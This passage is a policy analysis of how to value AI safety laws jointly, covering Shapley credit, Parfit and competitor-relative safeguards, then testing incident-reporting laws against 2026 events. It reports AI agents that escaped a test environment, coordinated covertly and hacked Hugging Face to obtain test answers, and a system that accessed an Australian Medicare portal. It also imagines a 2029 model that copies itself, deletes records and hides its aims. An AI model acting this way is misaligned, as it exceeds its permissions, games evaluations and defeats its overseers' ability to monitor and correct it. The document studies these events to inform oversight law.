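| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

A law that closes one of the three companies lowers the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, because the outcome is overdetermined and the other two companies would still be likely to cause it. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own closure would make little difference. The three separate reductions add up to less than nine points, but a law that closes all three companies lowers the risk by 89.28 points.

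Overdetermination matters much less when each risk is small. If each company independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would add 0.99 percentage points to the total risk and the third 0.98, so judging them one at a time would be nearly right. But if all three used the same training method, and the only danger was that it might be unsafe, the second and third would add almost nothing. The example also leaves out competition. A third company may make the other two hurry, and would then add more risk than its own work creates.

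### Risk relative to competitors

Some AI companies have written this kind of reasoning into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered how much their models add to the risk already posed by competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

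OpenAI's framework set stricter conditions. The company would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition limits a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and one careless company scored 20, every company with OpenAI's rule could drop from 80 to 21.

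Standards can also fall even if no company is careless, in what Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1 per cent a month, and each considers its own increase acceptable, the risk is 3.3 times as high after a year.

The companies may also underestimate how much risk their own models add. A terrorist might use a well-known model with weak safeguards instead of a more dangerous one that few people have heard of, or combine two models with different strengths. Bad medical advice harms more people if more companies' models give it, regardless of how bad the worst model is.

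Google DeepMind argues in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That may be true, but it is a better argument for a law binding every company than for any one company doing less.

Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to make him ill. Masks would save him only if he wore them in at least four of the mines, so each mine's owner can say that protecting him would have made no difference. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway.

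### Acts that do harm only together

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described two people who shot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made him worse off. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

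In another of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and together they cause severe pain. Unlike the gunmen in the shooting, each torturer adds some pain, although nobody can notice it. The rising risk from ten companies is like the torturers' case, because an accurate test of one company would find a small effect, while the case of the three developers is closer to the shooting.

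Björn Petersson, another philosopher, suggests that each shot is wrong because it is causally related to the death, even though the death would have happened without that shot. This may be a good way to assign blame, but it doesn't help to choose a policy, because that choice depends on what the policy would change.

The argument needs a limit, or any useless policy could count as part of a successful package. If both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Fred Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Similarly, if a package works just as well without a school course on AI, the course should get no credit for the package's success.

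### A reporting duty and a power to halt training

Suppose Congress is considering two laws. One makes developers report dangerous behaviour in their models, and the other lets a regulator halt training.

| Laws in force | Gain in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Reporting duty only | 0 |
| Power to halt only | 1 point |
| Both | 6 points |

Without the power, the regulator can't stop the dangers it learns about through the duty, and without the duty it seldom learns about them in time to use the power. So the duty adds nothing if Congress considers it first, and five points if the law granting the power is already in force.

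The laws also have costs. If the duty costs the equivalent of 0.5 points and the power costs 2, each does more harm than good by itself. An analyst who tests them separately will reject both, although together they are worth 3.5 points after costs.

Testing policies one at a time can also make them look too good. Suppose an audit rule and a whistleblower law would often bring the same warning to the same official. Each would add 4 points alone, but both together would add only 5. An analyst who sums the separate results will expect 8 points and may not notice that the second policy adds only 1. If the second policy has drawbacks equivalent to 2 points, Congress should pass only one.

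### Dividing the credit

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the credit for a joint result. Each policy's share, called its Shapley value, is the average of what it adds when the policies are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Added by the duty | Added by the power to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Duty first | 0 | 6 |
| Power first | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 |

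The general formula for policy *i* in a package of *n* policies is

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*B* and *i*) − *v*(*B*)]

where the sum covers all *n*! orders, *B* is the set of policies that come before *i* in an order, and *v* is the gain from a set of policies. The shares always add up to the total gain. Policies that contribute equally get equal shares, and a policy that never adds anything gets none. Applied to blame, the formula gives each of the three developers 29.76 points of the 89.28-point risk, which seems fairer than 2.88.

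A fair division of credit can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the regulator already has the power to halt training, and the duty would cost the equivalent of 3 points. Congress should pass the duty because passing it would add 5 points, even though its Shapley value of 2.5 is less than its cost. If instead the power has no chance of passing and the duty costs 2 points, the duty's Shapley value is more than its cost, even though the duty would achieve nothing.

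For two policies, the Shapley value equals a policy's expected gain if the other has a 50 per cent chance of being in force. A decision-maker who has a better estimate of that chance should use it instead. If the power to halt has a 20 per cent chance of passing regardless of the duty, the duty is worth 20 per cent of 5 points, or 1 point.

Parfit used two rescue missions to make the same criticism of dividing credit. In the first, four people can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth can either join them or save ten others alone. Joining would give the fifth person a share of 20 lives, which looks better than ten, but the miners don't need the help and the ten others would die. In the second, all four people are needed, and one of them could save 50 others alone. That person's share is only 25 lives, but leaving to save the 50 would let 100 people die.

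In both cases, the right comparison is between everything that happens if the person joins and everything that happens if they don't. In the second mission, this credits each of the four rescuers with 100 lives, or 400 in total, although only 100 people are saved. This overcounting doesn't matter to a rescuer choosing what to do, but it does to a donor who funds separate campaigns for the duty and the power. If both laws pass, one campaign can claim 5 points and the other 6, although the package is worth only 6.

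### Policies that make later ones possible

Some policies do little by themselves but make a later policy possible. For example, the AI Futures Project added a crash programme for verification technology to *AI 2040* because the pause in the story depended on it. In a test without a pause, the programme would have appeared to achieve almost nothing.

The technology has to show, among other things, that a data centre is not secretly training a more powerful model. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo suggested limiting the speed of the connections between chips, which would make training extremely inefficient but still let the data centre answer customers' questions. Inspectors from other countries could check the building without reading customers' conversations. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* recommends work on converting existing data centres in this way and on developing methods to audit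 AI systems without revealing private information.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. The AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort to hide chips, begun a year before a deal, could secretly obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if the United States carried out its side of the plan well. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a secret project could do with it.

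To value the research, the analyst has to include the deal it might make possible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments will want a deal in time, and that a deal would raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points. If the research raises the chance that the technology is ready from 20 to 60 per cent, it raises the chance of a good outcome by 10% × 40% × 30, or 1.2 percentage points. This assumes that a deal can't work without the technology, and that having the technology doesn't make the governments more likely to want a deal.

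Verification research may well make the two governments keener on a deal. In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but said that "maybe there could be a deal" on superintelligence if appropriate verification were possible. If the research also raised the chance that both governments want a deal from 10 to 12 per cent, its value would rise to 1.56 points. One witness's tentative remark is weak evidence for that increase, but it suggests that verification could matter even to people who are unenthusiastic about cooperation.

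Governments have to start the research before they know whether they will need it. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends 23 preparatory policies, six of them on verification. They include prizes, shared facilities for testing AI hardware, and a data centre whose activity is fully verifiable. The report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP does not assume that governments will have to slow AI down. It prefers policies that cost little, or have other clear benefits, even if the dangers turn out to be unlikely.

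This is a good standard for enabling policies because the later policy may never arrive. Supporters also have to show that the obstacle they want to remove is the one blocking the later policy. If China would refuse a deal even with perfect verification, better chips for checking data centres won't bring a deal closer.

### Which policy should come first

Kokotajlo now thinks serious domestic regulation should come before the deal with China, partly because it would make the deal more likely. On the podcast he added that domestic rules may be easier to achieve and that many Americans want them whatever China does. China hawks oppose domestic restrictions until China accepts the same ones, an order he considers politically unrealistic.

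The hawks' worry is still serious. An American limit on AI research might help China catch up, and China would then have less reason to sign a deal. Suppose a deal is worth 30 points and has a 10 per cent chance without domestic regulation, for an expected gain of 3 points. If regulation does 2 points of harm whenever no deal follows, regulating first is better only if it raises the chance of a deal to about 16 per cent or more. Rules that barely slow American companies would do much less harm, so they wouldn't need to raise the chance of a deal as much.

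The AI Futures Project has since suggested writing a full scenario for a "domestic-first" version of its plan. The United States would regulate enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which would require a long slowdown. Other countries might do the same without a treaty, and if they didn't, the United States could seek a deal later. Whoever writes the scenario would have to explain what China does during the slowdown.

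IFP recommends both a dialogue with China and stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead and provide more time and leverage. They may do that, but they could also make China less willing to talk. Because one policy can weaken another in the same package, analysts should test such pairs together even if each policy looks useful alone.

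### When a small law gets in the way

A small law can also make a larger one less likely. Voters may think the government has dealt with the problem, or members of Congress may be unwilling to take up a second AI bill after a hard fight over the first. Suppose a small law is worth 1 point on its own, and a stronger law worth 10 points has a 30 per cent chance of passing without it. The small law's total expected value falls to zero if it reduces that chance to 20 per cent, and rises to 2 points if it increases the chance to 40 per cent.

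Research on climate policy offers some evidence that a small policy can give false comfort. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling people how little the default would achieve helped prevent this loss of support. Choices in an experiment may differ from votes in a legislature, but these results suggest that supporters of a small AI law should openly describe it as small.

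The treaties on the ozone layer show how a weak policy can help prepare the way for a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation but set no limits on ozone-damaging chemicals. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened them in 1990. The Vienna Convention gave them a place to negotiate, but it was not the only reason they acted, since scientists had also reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985.

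Inaction can also lead to bad laws. IFP worries that if serious harms catch governments unprepared, public pressure could lead to poorly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. A modest law that gives officials information and expertise might be valuable because it reduces demand for drastic measures. Someone who thinks that only a drastic measure can prevent disaster would see this effect as a drawback.

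Putting the whole package in one bill is one way to avoid using political will on only half of it. Suppose the reporting duty and the power to halt training each have an independent 50 per cent chance of passing. There is a 25 per cent chance that both pass, which gains 6 points, and a 25 per cent chance that only the power passes, which gains 1 point, so the expected gain is 1.75 points. A combined bill with at least a 30 per cent chance of passing would do better, even though either law alone is much more likely to pass.

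### When to test a package

In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew part of his earlier argument. He now thought that a person deciding how to act never needs to consider the effects of what a whole group does, and should instead predict what the others will do and choose whatever has the best expected result. He imagined a map on which better outcomes are higher ground. Someone acting alone can move only along a row or column, like a rook in chess, while people acting together can also move diagonally, like a queen.

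The right test for a policy therefore depends on what the decision-maker can change. A campaigner for the reporting duty should test the duty alone, using realistic probabilities for the other laws it depends on. A congressional committee that can put several laws in one bill should also test them as a package.

Parfit's map also helps with the decision to adopt a policy before the others it needs.

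| Result of adopting it alone | On the map | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | A slope | A power to halt training, if it costs little | Adopt it |
| No different | A flat valley | A reporting duty, if it costs nothing | Adopt it if the other law has any chance |
| Worse | A lower peak | An American pause that gives China the lead | Wait for the other side, or make it conditional |

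Almost every law has some drawback, and Parfit points out that when a step achieves nothing by itself, even a small drawback makes taking it alone worse than doing nothing. If the reporting duty loses 0.5 points either way but gains 5 once a regulator can halt training, it is still worth passing first when that power has more than a 10 per cent chance of following.

A conditional law avoids much of this risk. Congress could pass the reporting duty now but have it take effect only when a regulator gains the power to act on reports. Many treaties similarly take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. This prevents the first policy from taking effect without the second, but it also gives up anything the first might have done to bring about the second.

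An analyst can't test every possible package, because IFP's 23 recommendations alone could form more than eight million combinations. A more practical method is to test the whole package first, then remove one policy at a time and see whether the result gets worse. If two policies duplicate each other, removing either one alone will make no difference, so the analyst should drop only one before testing again. The analyst should also separately test pairs that seem likely to help or obstruct each other.

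Supporters who defend a policy as part of a package should say which other policies it needs and how likely those are to pass. If a reporting duty gains 5 points only if a power to halt training also passes, and that power has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the duty is worth a twentieth of a point.

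## A test case: incident-reporting laws and the AI breaches of 2026

The reporting duty in the earlier examples resembles real laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, which make AI developers report serious incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's AI systems broke into another company's computers and gained access to an Australian government portal, so we can now try the whole method on real events.

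### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to, and makes them report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury
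- a catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the threat to the public is imminent, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The report can be very short. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

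Summaries of the law differ on who has to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a reporting duty for large developers, but ZwillGen, another law firm, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) say it covers every frontier developer. The fines apply to large developers. O'Melveny puts them at up to $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general has to seek them.

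Few people will see the reports. CalMatters (2025) found that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and companies may black out anything they label a trade secret before legislators and the governor read them. The state may also share a report with the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary of the incidents it has heard about.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. New York allows only 72 hours for a report, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, after all the events described here.

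The EU's AI Act also requires a report only after harm has occurred, but the harm can be less severe. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

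### What the FRONTIER bill would add

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident appears to be copied from California's with a few words left out. Without those words, theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has happened. The report would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer and could demand more detail by regulation. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

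For a reporting duty to change the outcome, the government must be able to act on what it learns, and the bill also provides that power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The threshold for catastrophe is again 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the government could learn about many incidents it had no power to act on.

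A rival federal bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, goes further in one respect by requiring developers to report both incidents and certain dangerous capabilities, for example evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself. The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

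| | Does it require harm? | Time to report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
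| FRONTIER bill | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Moran's bill | No | 7 days | Introduced in June 2026 |

The FRONTIER bill has moved slowly since July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

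The default future without the FRONTIER bill therefore still includes reporting duties, because California's law is in force and New York's is about to be. The bill's marginal contribution is the wider definition, a federal body to read the reports, and the power to suspend a model, minus whatever it takes away from the states.

### Who said what about the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. They escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without anybody telling them to.

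| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports |

The victim therefore told the public about the attack before the developer knew of its own involvement. OpenAI added the attacker's identity on 21 July.

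In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition that the three states share and concluded that arguably no law required the company to report the incident. Nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only on grounds of deception. The agents did try to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may have just used every means available, and in July nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide it. The condition concerning the test's design is probably met, because the test measured hacking and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought that a breach with limited costs and no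 injuries was far from the kind of disaster the law is meant to address.

I think this last condition is less settled than they suggest. In August METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An official who read that might well conclude that the catastrophic risk was higher. But it took an outside investigation to uncover this, and California's reporting deadline would have passed three weeks before the investigators published. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report an incident only once it knows what the incident means, even though the report is supposed to help people work that out.

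European law is no clearer. A breach of a company's data might count as serious harm to property, or as a violation of fundamental rights if it exposed personal information, but lawyers could dispute both interpretations for months.

### Would the outcome have been different without the laws?

To apply the first three steps of the test, we suppose that 2026 had no reporting laws but was otherwise the same. Hugging Face still detects the attack and announces it to warn its users. On 20 July OpenAI's managers learn that their agents were responsible for it and have to decide whether to admit this.

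They probably would. Hugging Face had good reason to keep looking for the attacker, and many OpenAI employees must have known or guessed the connection. If it had leaked a month later, OpenAI would have had to explain its silence as well as the breach.

Putting California's law back changes very little. If the law applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to file its short statement, two weeks after it had told the public. The deadline therefore didn't affect the timing, though the law may have influenced managers less directly. When a company's lawyers can't tell whether a report is mandatory, telling the public early is the safer course. California also forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that praised its own controls while concealing an escape might break that rule. If these pressures raised the chance of a prompt admission from,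 say, 90 to 95 per cent, the law had a small effect on disclosure, an intermediate outcome.

The FRONTIER bill's stricter rules would not have changed the timing either, even if they had been fully in force in July. An AI agent that escapes from its test environment and attacks a third party looks like a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. The 72-hour reporting window would have run from 20 July to 23 July, and OpenAI published on 21 July.

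The report's contents might have mattered more than its date. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first announcement left open, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether anything similar had happened before, and how and how quickly the company noticed. The answers determine whether the breach was a warning about the models or about one badly built test. Neither California's form nor the FRONTIER bill's minimum reporting requirements would have provided them, though federal officials could ask for more once they had written the necessary regulation.

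Even complete answers would have helped only if the agency receiving them could act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to stop using a model. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could, but only after finding that the agents posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that agents that attack one company without instructions may next attack a hospital network. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the company had already fixed the test environment.

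So the laws of 2026 didn't change this outcome, and a considerably stronger law probably wouldn't have either. This is weaker evidence against reporting duties than it appears, because the Hugging Face breach, like other well-known incidents, came out anyway. A duty to report is most valuable for incidents that would otherwise stay secret, and those are missing from the public record. Supporters can't cite the missing incidents as evidence either, since nobody knows how many there are.

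### The Medicare portal

A second incident is closer to the kind that a reporting duty is meant for. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In the first incident, the victim had spoken in July, before the developer did.

How much a binding deadline would have helped depends on when in August OpenAI found out.

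| OpenAI learned on | Days it took to tell Australia | Days saved by a 15-day deadline | Days saved by a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 40 | 25 | 37 |
| 15 August | 26 | 11 | 23 |
| 31 August | 10 | 0 | 7 |

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the warning one to five weeks earlier. California's 15-day deadline might have made no difference. With the extra time, Australian officials could have closed the security gap, searched their records for other intruders and told patients if anyone had seen their data.

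The reporting deadline would not have shortened the longer delay, between the access in June and its discovery in August, because no reporting clock starts until the developer knows about the incident. That delay lasted at least 32 days and perhaps as many as 91. Discovery also took longer than disclosure in July, when OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and only a day to disclose it. In both cases, a duty to monitor agents and search the logs promptly could have saved more time than a duty to report.

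A strict deadline could even make detection worse. If the deadline is counted from when a company has reason to believe that something happened, a company can gain time by not looking hard. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report whatever an assessment finds but doesn't have to carry one out properly, it has a reason to skip the assessment. California's rule on internal models has this form, since it requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments.

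If the FRONTIER bill had been law and had covered the access to the portal, OpenAI would have had to report it to an official in Washington. The bill's reporting section does not require developers to tell the organisation whose system the model got into. The official would have had to withhold the report from anyone without a specific need to know, so Australia would have received it only if the official decided that it had such a need. A single sentence requiring developers to notify victims would have helped the Australians more than the federal report.

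The existing laws probably didn't cover the access. It caused no death, injury or enormous damage, so again it could meet the Californian definition only through deception. It might meet the European definition if it broke laws protecting Europeans, but that seems unlikely for an Australian health portal.

An earlier warning might have changed the outcome for a patient whose records were at risk. But it is hard to name a decision it would have changed that bears on whether people keep control of AI. People already knew by August that OpenAI's agents could break out and attack strangers, so a second example a few weeks sooner would have somewhat strengthened an existing worry.

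### A future in which the report decides

Neither incident was pivotal, so the fourth step is to look for one that would be. Unlike in 2026, the developer would have to be the only one who knew about the incident, and the reader of the report would have to be able to act on it.

Suppose that in March 2029 engineers at a frontier developer find that their newest model, which the company uses only for its own research, has been copying itself to computers it was not supposed to use and deleting the records. The copies never reach another organisation's systems, so there is no outside victim who could make the incident public. The managers plan to let the model take charge of training its successor, starting in three weeks.

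Without a reporting duty, the company removes the copies, improves its monitoring and keeps to the schedule. If the law requires a report, it files one within 72 hours. The Under Secretary's staff realise what the report means and bring in outside researchers, and the Secretary suspends internal use of the model for 45 days. The researchers discover that the model has been hiding its aims. The company then builds the successor without the model's help, averting the disaster that would have followed.

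Four things depart from the default. The reporting duty, with the FRONTIER bill's wide definition, does not count as one because it is the policy under test. The ranges below cover the period to the end of 2030 and are the author's own illustration, not a published forecast.

| Departure from conditions in December 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has the power to stop a model over an incident like this | 20% | 50% |
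| A serious warning sign occurs that outsiders would not learn of in time | 30% | 70% |
| The developer reports it, but only because it has to | 10% | 40% |
| Officials understand the report and act before it is too late | 15% | 40% |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier departures have happened.

The main evidence that a regulator could be given this power is the FRONTIER bill itself. Two members of opposing parties proposed emergency orders within days of the Hugging Face breach, so the idea is much less unusual than it was a year earlier. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for both mandatory incident reporting and an authority to halt dangerous models, as Lau and colleagues note. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California's new recommendations for AI legislation include ways for the state to respond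 to emergencies. But control of Congress and the White House will be split between the parties from January 2027, when the new Democratic majorities take their seats, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. The power would also have to cover an incident that has not yet hurt anyone, and it is doubtful that the bill's threshold would allow that.

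A warning sign known only to a company is more plausible. Companies use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, and Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between these models and the public ones to grow. I kept the high figure from being higher because company employees often talk and many incidents have victims.

The third range is low because a developer that takes safety seriously may report without a law, as OpenAI did in July and September, and one that is determined to hide something may ignore the law. The FRONTIER bill's fine of $1 million a day is small relative to the spending that puts a company in the bill's top tier, which is at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day. The duty changes the behaviour of developers that would rather keep quiet but won't break the law to do so.

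Acting in time may be the step most likely to fail. The Under Secretary's office does not exist yet. Its staff would have to recognize within three weeks that a brief report about some deleted records was an emergency, and then persuade the Secretary to stop one of the country's most valuable companies from using its best model.

Multiplying the first two rows gives a chance of 6 to 35 per cent that a regulator can act and that only the developer knows of something worth acting on. Multiplying all four gives a chance of 0.09 to 5.6 per cent that the duty leads to an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. Either extreme requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, so a figure near the middle, such as the geometric mean of about 0.7 per cent, is more reasonable.

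An intervention may not change the outcome, because the model may have been harmless or another company may make the same mistake a month later. If one intervention in ten prevents a catastrophe, the reporting duty improves the chance of a good outcome by about 0.07 percentage points, with a range from 0.009 to 0.56. At the price assumed for the audit law, $20 billion per point, that is worth about $1.4 billion, and $180 million at the bottom of the range. A short report takes a developer a few days of staff time, so on these numbers the duty is easily worth having. But if the duty made companies search less carefully for trouble, and this lowered the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 points, the middle estimate of its net effect would be negative.

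### How far-fetched is it?

The scenario begins when an AI system escapes from a test that its developer thought secure and does something serious that nobody asked for. The developer finds out only afterwards. All of this has now happened with models that OpenAI was using internally, one of which the public had never seen. Before July 2026, a critic could have called this opening contrived.

The scenario is also realistic in assuming that only the company knows about the incident. OpenAI alone knew about the access to the portal for between 10 and 40 days, unless Australian officials had noticed it themselves. If OpenAI learned of the access before 20 August, that period was longer than the scenario's three weeks.

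The other half of the story has much less support. No regulator has yet received a confidential report of this kind and stopped a model because of it. There was also no clear case in 2026 of a developer that wanted to stay silent and disclosed an incident only because a law required it, though such a case would be hard to recognise from outside because companies rarely admit that they would have preferred to say nothing. Events have made the incident and the secrecy more credible, but the effect of the law and the competence of the officials still rest on argument.

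That points to the parts of a reporting law most worth improving. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt. They would accept a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has the incident under control. They also want the agency to have investigative powers, so that it can ask its own questions when a report lacks detail. These changes would mainly help officials understand a report in time to act. If they doubled the chance that officials act, from 15 to 30 per cent at the low end and from 40 to 80 per cent at the high end, they would double the value of the reporting duty.

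The same paper criticizes some state laws for stopping officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal use of AI. A warning that reaches only a state agency will probably lead to no action, because the federal government usually leads on national security. In the scenario, if Illinois had received the report and had not passed it on, the managers could have kept to their schedule.

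A federal law could fix this and still do harm through a separate clause. Section 9 of the FRONTIER bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If the final definition of an incident left something out, no state could add it. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An analyst who tested only the reporting clause would score both versions the same. But if Congress left "loss of control" undefined and a developer's lawyers decided that copying files didn't count, the managers could lawfully say nothing under the bill's July text, while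 California could still require them to report under Trahan's revision.
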